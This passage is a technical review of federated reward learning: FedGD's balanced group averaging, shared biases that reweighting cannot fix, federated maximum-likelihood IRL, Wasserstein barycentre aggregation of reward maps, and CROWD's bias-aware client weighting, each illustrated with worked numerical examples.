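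In the unbalanced test, one local step moved nearly 97% of the wrong pairs in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2.1% of them. With balanced groups, ten steps corrected 92.0%. Equalised sampling brought the average margin back to −3.7, and ten steps then corrected 90.6% of the wrong pairs.

Unequal group sizes may not be the whole cause. The unbalanced model was initially 98% accurate for the group that preferred simple and humorous responses, so it must have favoured both traits. Three-quarters of the clients preferred simple responses, but they were evenly divided on humour. Chance in the sampling might have led the model to favour humour, and drawing a client from every group in every round would also reduce that problem.

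The advantage of federated averaging over pooled training also depends on the learning rate. It largely disappeared when the researchers made the rate ten times smaller. They conclude that the advantage requires each client's model to move substantially towards that client's preferences before the server averages the models.

### How FedGD finds and balances the groups

In practice, the server has no record of which group each client belongs to, so Kim and colleagues' full method, FedGD, uses the first half of its rounds to identify each client's group.

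The server starts with several "expert" models, usually four, and assigns clients to them at random. Every 20 rounds, each client tests all the experts on comparisons it held back and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets every expert to a common reference model, so none retains what it learned from its previous clients. Between reassignments, clients train the expert they have joined. The server samples each group equally often and doesn't force the groups to be the same size.

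After the last reassignment, the server fixes the groups, discards the experts and trains a new reward model from scratch. It continues to sample the groups equally, and it averages in two stages. Within group *k*, it weights each client *c* by its number of comparisons $N_c$. It then gives every group that took part in the round the same weight:

$$\bar\phi_k = \frac{\sum_{c \in k} N_c\,\phi_c}{\sum_{c \in k} N_c}, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} \bar\phi_k$$

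where *G* is the number of those groups. Suppose a reward model has one parameter. Two clients from the first group have 300 and 100 comparisons and return values of 1.0 and 0.6, and one client from the second group has 100 comparisons and returns −0.5. Ordinary averaging gives 0.62. FedGD gets 0.9 for the first group and −0.5 for the second, which average to 0.2. A client with a lot of data can still dominate its own group, but not the others.

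In the last step, every client receives the shared model and fine-tunes it locally. The server never sees the resulting personal reward models.

The number of experts made little difference to accuracy. FedGD recovered the true groups exactly with four experts. With two, it separated clients who preferred simple responses from those who preferred expert ones, but each group still mixed clients with different humour preferences. Accuracy after ten steps was still 91.0%, because these two groups were enough to correct the sampling.

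Weighting groups equally gives each client in a small group more influence on the shared model than a client in a large one. In the unbalanced test, a client in a group of five had three times as much influence as a client in a group of 15. This is reasonable if the small group has a legitimate preference, but five clients who share an error also form a group, and a server without access to their comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. The other clients can undo some of the effect on their own models by fine-tuning them.

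### How large the advantage is

The jump from 61.8% to 92.4% overstates what FedGD adds in practice. That experiment used the true groups, and FedGD needs another 200 rounds to find them. Plain averaging also did well with 400 rounds. The table shows the results for both methods, in percent, with 400 rounds each.

| Test | Plain averaging | FedGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced simulated groups, 10 local steps | 90.6 | 92.4 |
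| Unbalanced simulated groups, 80 local steps | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 34 real annotators, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, 240 steps | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| 34 real annotators, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, 240 steps | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| 34 real annotators, 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 240 steps | 71.5 | 72.4 |

Unequal groups therefore slow plain averaging but don't stop it from working. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is faster adaptation, which matters most when clients have little computing power. In an earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) likewise found that one shared starting point can serve clients better than several if they can fine-tune it long enough.

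The results for real people are much less certain. The annotators had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers tested each person's reward model on 50 comparisons. The difference between 63.0% and 64.4% amounts to about 24 of 1,700 answers and comes from a single training run. FedGD's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across annotators, about what one would expect from testing on only 50 comparisons each. FedGD was ahead with all three language models, but the tests all used the same annotators, so they aren't independent.

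These annotators may also have agreed with each other too much for FedGD to help. With Gemma, plain averaging predicted 71.3% of their choices before any fine-tuning and 71.5% afterwards. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' point that the annotators had met to agree on standards. A better test would use people who are known to disagree.

FedBiscuit did poorly in the same experiments. With balanced simulated groups, its accuracy after ten local steps was 66.9%, compared with 92.5% for plain averaging. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence against training a separate model for each group, but separate models for the true groups reached about 92%, so separation alone can't explain the result. FedBiscuit's limited updates may be part of the reason. With 40 equal clients, four clusters and five clients per round, the updates after initial training add up to only ten or twelve full rounds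 of ordinary averaging.

Fine-tuning also requires each client to have enough comparisons. Kim and colleagues included only annotators with at least 100 comparisons in each part of the dataset. The annotator with a single comparison in Wu and colleagues' benchmark would have almost nothing to fine-tune on.

Other methods adapt to clients without averaging all their preferences. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes each client's preferences with a short list of numbers that adjusts a shared selector. When a client has little data, these numbers tend to become uninformative, so the method also draws on the estimates for similar clients. Koo and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed FedBiscuit on HH-RLHF. However, in their published formula, the adjustment to the selector's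 outputs for A and B depends on the client but not on the responses. Taken literally, this would make the selector favour position A or B rather than a kind of response. The server also sorts clients into groups of equal size, which could again force a small minority to share a group with others.

In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each client trains its own reward model for images and text, and the clients jointly train a router that chooses which reward model scores each input. The reward models stay separate, but the router determines which client's bias affects the shared policy.

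### A bias that every client shares

Equalised sampling changes how much each group counts, so it can correct a bias only if some groups have it and others don't. Suppose that without any bias, client *c* would return a parameter $\theta_c$, and that a shared bias adds *b* to everyone's. With weights $w_c$ that sum to 1, the server gets

$$\sum_c w_c(\theta_c + b) = \sum_c w_c\,\theta_c + b$$

Changing the weights doesn't correct a bias that every client shares. If all clients overvalue long answers, equalising the groups won't reduce the reward for length. A majority vote among the selectors doesn't help either, because they all learn the same preference.

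If Kim and colleagues are right that averaging works because it cancels what clients disagree about and strengthens what they have in common, it would preserve a shared bias especially well. Local fine-tuning can't be expected to remove the bias, because each client's own comparisons contain it. The bias wouldn't lower the measured accuracy either, since the test compares predictions with the same client's choices.

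Clients all start from the same language model, so they can also share a bias that is in none of their comparisons. Kim and colleagues' 40 simulated clients had about 48,000 comparisons in total, roughly half the number Christian and colleagues needed to offset most of the difference between two base models.

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, proposes that a client should join a federation only if it does better than it would alone. The overview distinguishes a system's actual usefulness to the client from the client's estimate of it, which comes from feedback and outcomes. If the feedback is biased, a client could appear to gain from the federation while actually losing.

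A brief search found no experiment that gives all clients the same bias and tests whether a federated method removes it. Kim and colleagues' simulated clients disagreed about both styles, so they shared no preference. Wu and colleagues' annotators may well have shared some biases, but the benchmark has no unbiased labels that would reveal them. A direct test would give simulated clients conflicting style preferences but the same bias towards longer answers, then measure the reward gap for length after averaging, after equalised sampling and after fine-tuning.

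To correct a shared bias, the server could audit the shared model with its own pairs and train it further on altered answers, as developers do with centralised data. Nobody appears to have tested this in a federated reward model. A client could also bring the bias back by fine-tuning the corrected model on its own biased comparisons.

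## Learning a shared reward from demonstrations that stay distributed

Instead of comparisons, clients may hold demonstrations, such as recordings of people steering a robot around their own homes. Demonstrations are harder to combine because they depend on local conditions. Someone driving the robot has to plan for a slippery floor, while someone comparing two finished attempts doesn't need to know how slippery it was.

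Suppose a robot can take a short route past a glass table, which saves 2 points of time, or a longer route that avoids the table. Hitting the table carries a penalty of 30 points. In one home, the robot hits the table on 5% of short trips, an expected loss of 1.5 points, so the operator takes the short route. In another home, it hits the table on 10% of short trips, an expected loss of 3 points, so the operator takes the long route. If a learner assumes a 5% chance in both homes, the first operator's choice implies a penalty below 40 and the second's implies one above 40, so the learner would conclude that the operators want different things. With the correct rates, both choices fit a single penalty between 20 and 40, which is a narrower range than either choice gives alone.

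Even with the right slip rates, the learner can infer the wrong cost if the operators themselves differ. If someone in the first home takes the long route out of habit, or because they wrongly believe the chance of slipping is 10%, the learner infers a cost above 40. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) note in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* that real demonstrators use different strategies as well as making mistakes.

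### Averaging rewards and plans

Jiang, Hong and colleagues propose federated maximum-likelihood IRL (F-ML-IRL) in *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization*. The method looks for the single reward that makes all the clients' demonstrations most probable. To calculate a demonstration's probability under a given reward, a client has to work out how a person with that reward would act, so each client alternates between planning and adjusting the reward.

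In the planning step, the client estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s* under the current reward. It then sets its policy by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

In the reward step, the client compares one demonstration with one attempt by its current policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(\text{demonstration}) - \sum_{t} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(\text{own attempt})\Bigr]$$

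Here θ denotes the reward's parameters and η is the step size. If the demonstrator crosses a rug once and the policy crosses it three times, the reward for crossing the rug falls.

After a set number of these steps, the server averages the reward parameters and the Q-values, with equal weight for each client. Averaging Q-values averages the log-odds of each choice. If one client's policy picks an action 90% of the time and another's picks it 50% of the time, the odds are 9 and 1, so the combined policy has odds of 3 and picks the action 75% of the time. With neural networks, the server averages the network parameters, which only approximates averaging the Q-values.

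The server averages both the clients' rewards and their Q-values because each depends on the other. A client that received a new reward but kept its old Q-values would compare the demonstrations with a plan made for a different reward. In tests on two simulated robots, averaging both worked better than averaging either one alone, and results could vary much more when the server didn't average the Q-values.

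Jiang and colleagues state a theorem that, as the number of rounds *M* grows, the policy approaches the best one for the current reward and the gradient of the likelihood approaches zero. If the step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, the main term in the policy's error is proportional to $\sqrt{T/M}$, where *T* is the number of local steps per round. The theorem therefore implies that training converges, but not that it converges to the true reward.

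The proof also appears to contain a mistake. One lemma bounds the difference between two sets of Q-values by γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the log-policies, but a later step uses (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, this replaces 99 with 0.01. With the lemma's constant, the proof would show that errors shrink from one round to the next only if each round had more than 500 local steps, and the experiments used five.

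Those experiments covered five simulated robots, with three or five clients and short or long demonstrations. Each client had a single demonstration from a trained agent, and the agents differed in skill. In 12 of 20 settings, F-ML-IRL beat all the methods that trained on each client's data separately without sharing anything. It scored higher than the same kind of IRL trained on pooled data in 10 of 20, winning by less than 5% and losing by up to 13%. This is a good result for a method that never pools the demonstrations, though it isn't evidence that keeping them apart improves the reward.

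### What F-ML-IRL assumes about demonstrators

The method assumes that every client has the same reward and environment. Jiang and colleagues allow demonstrators to differ in skill, but the algorithm does not represent skill, and every client uses the same planner. A less skilled demonstrator therefore changes the learned reward.

A planning bias would have the same effect at the fork in the path. Suppose the learner again assumes a discount factor of 0.95. One client's demonstrator has that discount factor and takes the far branch 99.5% of the time, while another client's is the short-sighted woman, who takes it 29% of the time. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the average is 64%, so the learner would estimate the far reward at 4.2 instead of 10. Adding more clients in the same proportions would not change the estimate.

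### Combining reward maps

In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) drop the assumption that clients share an environment. Each client runs maximum-entropy IRL once, using its own model of how its environment responds, and sends the resulting reward parameters to the server. In the glass table example, each home would use its own slip rate.

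The server uses these parameters to calculate each client's reward for every state and action on a common grid. It adds a constant to make all the rewards positive, then divides each client's rewards by their total so that they sum to 1, like a probability distribution. Finally, it combines the clients' rewards and fits reward parameters to the result by least squares.

The server combines the clients' maps by finding their Wasserstein barycentre, the map with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to all of them. If the reward in each map is pictured as a pile of sand, the squared Wasserstein distance between two maps is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work of moving sand is its amount times the square of the distance it moves.

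Suppose a corridor has five cells. One client has placed the goal in cell 2 and another has placed it in cell 4.

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Barycentre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the barycentre into either client's map requires moving all the sand one cell, at a cost of 1 × 1² = 1, while turning the average into either map requires moving half the sand two cells, at a cost of 0.5 × 2² = 2. In this method, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so averaging the clients' parameters gives the same result as averaging their maps cell by cell.

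The barycentre is better suited to errors about where a goal is than to differences in what clients want. If there is one goal in cell 3 and each client has misplaced it slightly, the barycentre puts it in the right place, while the average does not. But if the clients want different things, the barycentre sends the robot to a place that neither of them wants.

The constant that makes the rewards positive also matters. In this example, if it equals the value of the goal, the plain average has the same total cost as a map with its peak in cell 3, because sand already in the middle can cover part of the distance.

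### Does the barycentre reduce error?

Millard and Baheri bound the distance between the combined reward $\bar r$ and the true reward $r^*$:

$$\lVert \bar r - r^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,D\,Z}{d\,\sqrt{Z_{\min}}}\,\Bigl(\sum_i w_i e_i\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

Client *i* has weight $w_i$ and a total error of $e_i$ across the grid. *D* and *d* are the largest and smallest distances between cells, *Z* is the total of the true reward after adding the constant, and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest such total among the true reward and the clients' rewards. The loss in return from acting on the combined reward is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the left-hand side.

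The paper's abstract claims a proof that the barycentre is more faithful than averaging parameters, but neither theorem compares them. For a plain average of the maps, the triangle inequality bounds the error by $\sum_i w_i e_i$. In a five-cell corridor with *Z* and $Z_{\min}$ equal to 10 and an average client error of 1, the barycentre's bound is 36 and the average's is 1. This doesn't show that averaging is better in practice, since a bound can be far above the actual error. Neither method corrects a bias that all clients share.

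The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. In grid worlds, clients had different obstacles and chances of slipping, and the reward depended on the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle. The table shows the robot's success rate in percent.

| Grid | Clients | Averaging, clients' own grids | Barycentre, clients' own grids | Averaging, new grids | Barycentre, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
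| 5 × 5 | 3 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 81.6 | 89.1 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |

The barycentre was ahead in every comparison, although the standard deviations ranged from 7 to 23 points. Some clients had seen so few obstacles that their own rewards attracted the robot to obstacles, and the barycentre corrected this. In a further test on the clients' own grids, averaging succeeded 80.2% of the time and the barycentre 85.3% when five of the ten clients stopped training early. The two methods tied when all ten trained fully. These clients had incomplete rewards, which is a different problem from demonstrators who all plan badly in the same way.

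The barycentre also did better than averaging on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. On harder tasks, the researchers had to use coarse grids to keep the computation manageable, and the method did noticeably worse than averaging. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of grid points, so the 10,125 points they used for a two-jointed pendulum require a table of about 100 million distances.

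### Sites that are precise but biased

Another option is to change how much each site counts, rather than how the server combines rewards. A common approach gives more weight to sites whose results vary less. However, a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time produces very consistent data, so this rule can favour the most biased site.

*Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues, 2026) proposes CROWD, a method that weights clients by their estimated bias as well as their noise. Suppose site A overvalues speed by 2, site B overvalues smoothness by 0.5 and site C overvalues quietness by 0.5, and that A's noise variance is a tenth of B's or C's.

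| Weights based on | A | B | C | Squared bias of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 83% | 8% | 8% | 2.78 |
| Nothing (equal weights) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Low squared bias | 3% | 48% | 48% | 0.12 |

Nobody knows the true values, so the server has to estimate each site's bias from how the sites differ. In each round, every site sends the direction in which its data would change the shared model. The server subtracts the average direction from each one, which removes what the sites have in common and leaves each site's persistent difference from the average, plus noise.

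To separate persistent disagreement from noise, the server averages the disagreements over odd rounds and over even rounds, then takes the inner product of the two averages. Because the noise in the odd rounds is unrelated to the noise in the even rounds, it cancels on average and leaves the square of the persistent part.

The disagreements still understate the differences between sites, because each site's bias also shifts the average. With *n* sites, the expected squared disagreement of site *i* is

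$$s_i = \left(1 - \frac{2}{n}\right) q_i + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j q_j$$

where $q_i$ is its expected squared bias. In the example, the squared disagreements are 1.83, 0.58 and 0.58. Solving the equations recovers the squared biases of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. CROWD then makes each weight inversely proportional to the squared bias plus the noise variance divided by the number of samples.

This requires at least three clients, and their biases must be independent and average to zero across the population the clients come from. A bias shared by all the clients would leave their disagreements unchanged. Kuruzov and colleagues prove that the clients' reports cannot be used to test whether the biases average to zero. The biases must also point in sufficiently different directions, which the server can check roughly. If the biases seem too closely aligned, Kuruzov and colleagues recommend equal weights.

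The experiments tested CROWD in supervised learning, not on reward models. Most of the federations were artificial, including two that divided 1,797 scans of handwritten digits among eight sites. In one, different sites confused different digits, and the site with the worst labels had the most data. Giving more weight to sites with less noise produced 7% more excess error than equal weights, while CROWD produced 12.5% less. In the other, faulty detectors increased noise and bias together, and both methods reduced excess error by just over 20%. When each site held one real person's handwriting, CROWD reduced excess error by 10% with ten writers, but the gain disappeared with 40. CROWD did slightly worse than equal weights when training a small convolutional network on digit scans.

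CROWD could use the clients' reward updates in F-ML-IRL as its reports, but planning biases fit its assumptions poorly. People tend to be too short-sighted rather than too patient, so their errors may not average to zero. A site can also persistently disagree with the others because its floor is more slippery or its users want something else. CROWD would reduce that site's influence, whereas FedGD, from the previous section, would increase the influence of a small group with unusual preferences. CROWD also requires the server to see each client's update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

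### Where a model of the demonstrator would go

A limited search found no federated IRL method that models a demonstrator's cognitive bias. The closest methods assume a common reward but let the data differ. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one in which learners with separate demonstrations agree on a reward and a set of constraints.

To add such a model to F-ML-IRL, we would first change the planning step so that each client calculates Q-values the way its own demonstrator does, with a discount factor of 0.5 for the short-sighted woman and 0.95 for the patient demonstrator. Both clients' demonstrations would then imply a far reward of 10. The reward step would also have to change, because subtracting the policy's attempt from the demonstration gives the right gradient only if the demonstrator plans as the original method assumes.

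The server could no longer average the Q-values, because they would contain each demonstrator's bias. At the fork, the patient demonstrator values the far branch at 8.1 and the near one at 2.85, while the woman values them at 0.6 and 1.5. A policy based on the averages would take the far branch 90% of the time, which matches neither demonstrator's behavior. The server should therefore average only the reward, and the developer should use an unbiased planner to act on it. This might make training less stable, since results varied more in Jiang and colleagues' tests when the server didn't average the Q-values.

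Each client would still need to estimate how its demonstrator plans. It could do this locally by asking the demonstrator to complete a few tasks with an assigned reward, without sending the result to the server. The personal terms in Beliaev and Pedarsani's IRLEED could also stay with clients, although they describe mistaken goals and unreliable choices, not short-sightedness. Learning an entire planner from scratch would be much harder, because it has required thousands of tasks with known rewards, and one household is unlikely to provide that many.
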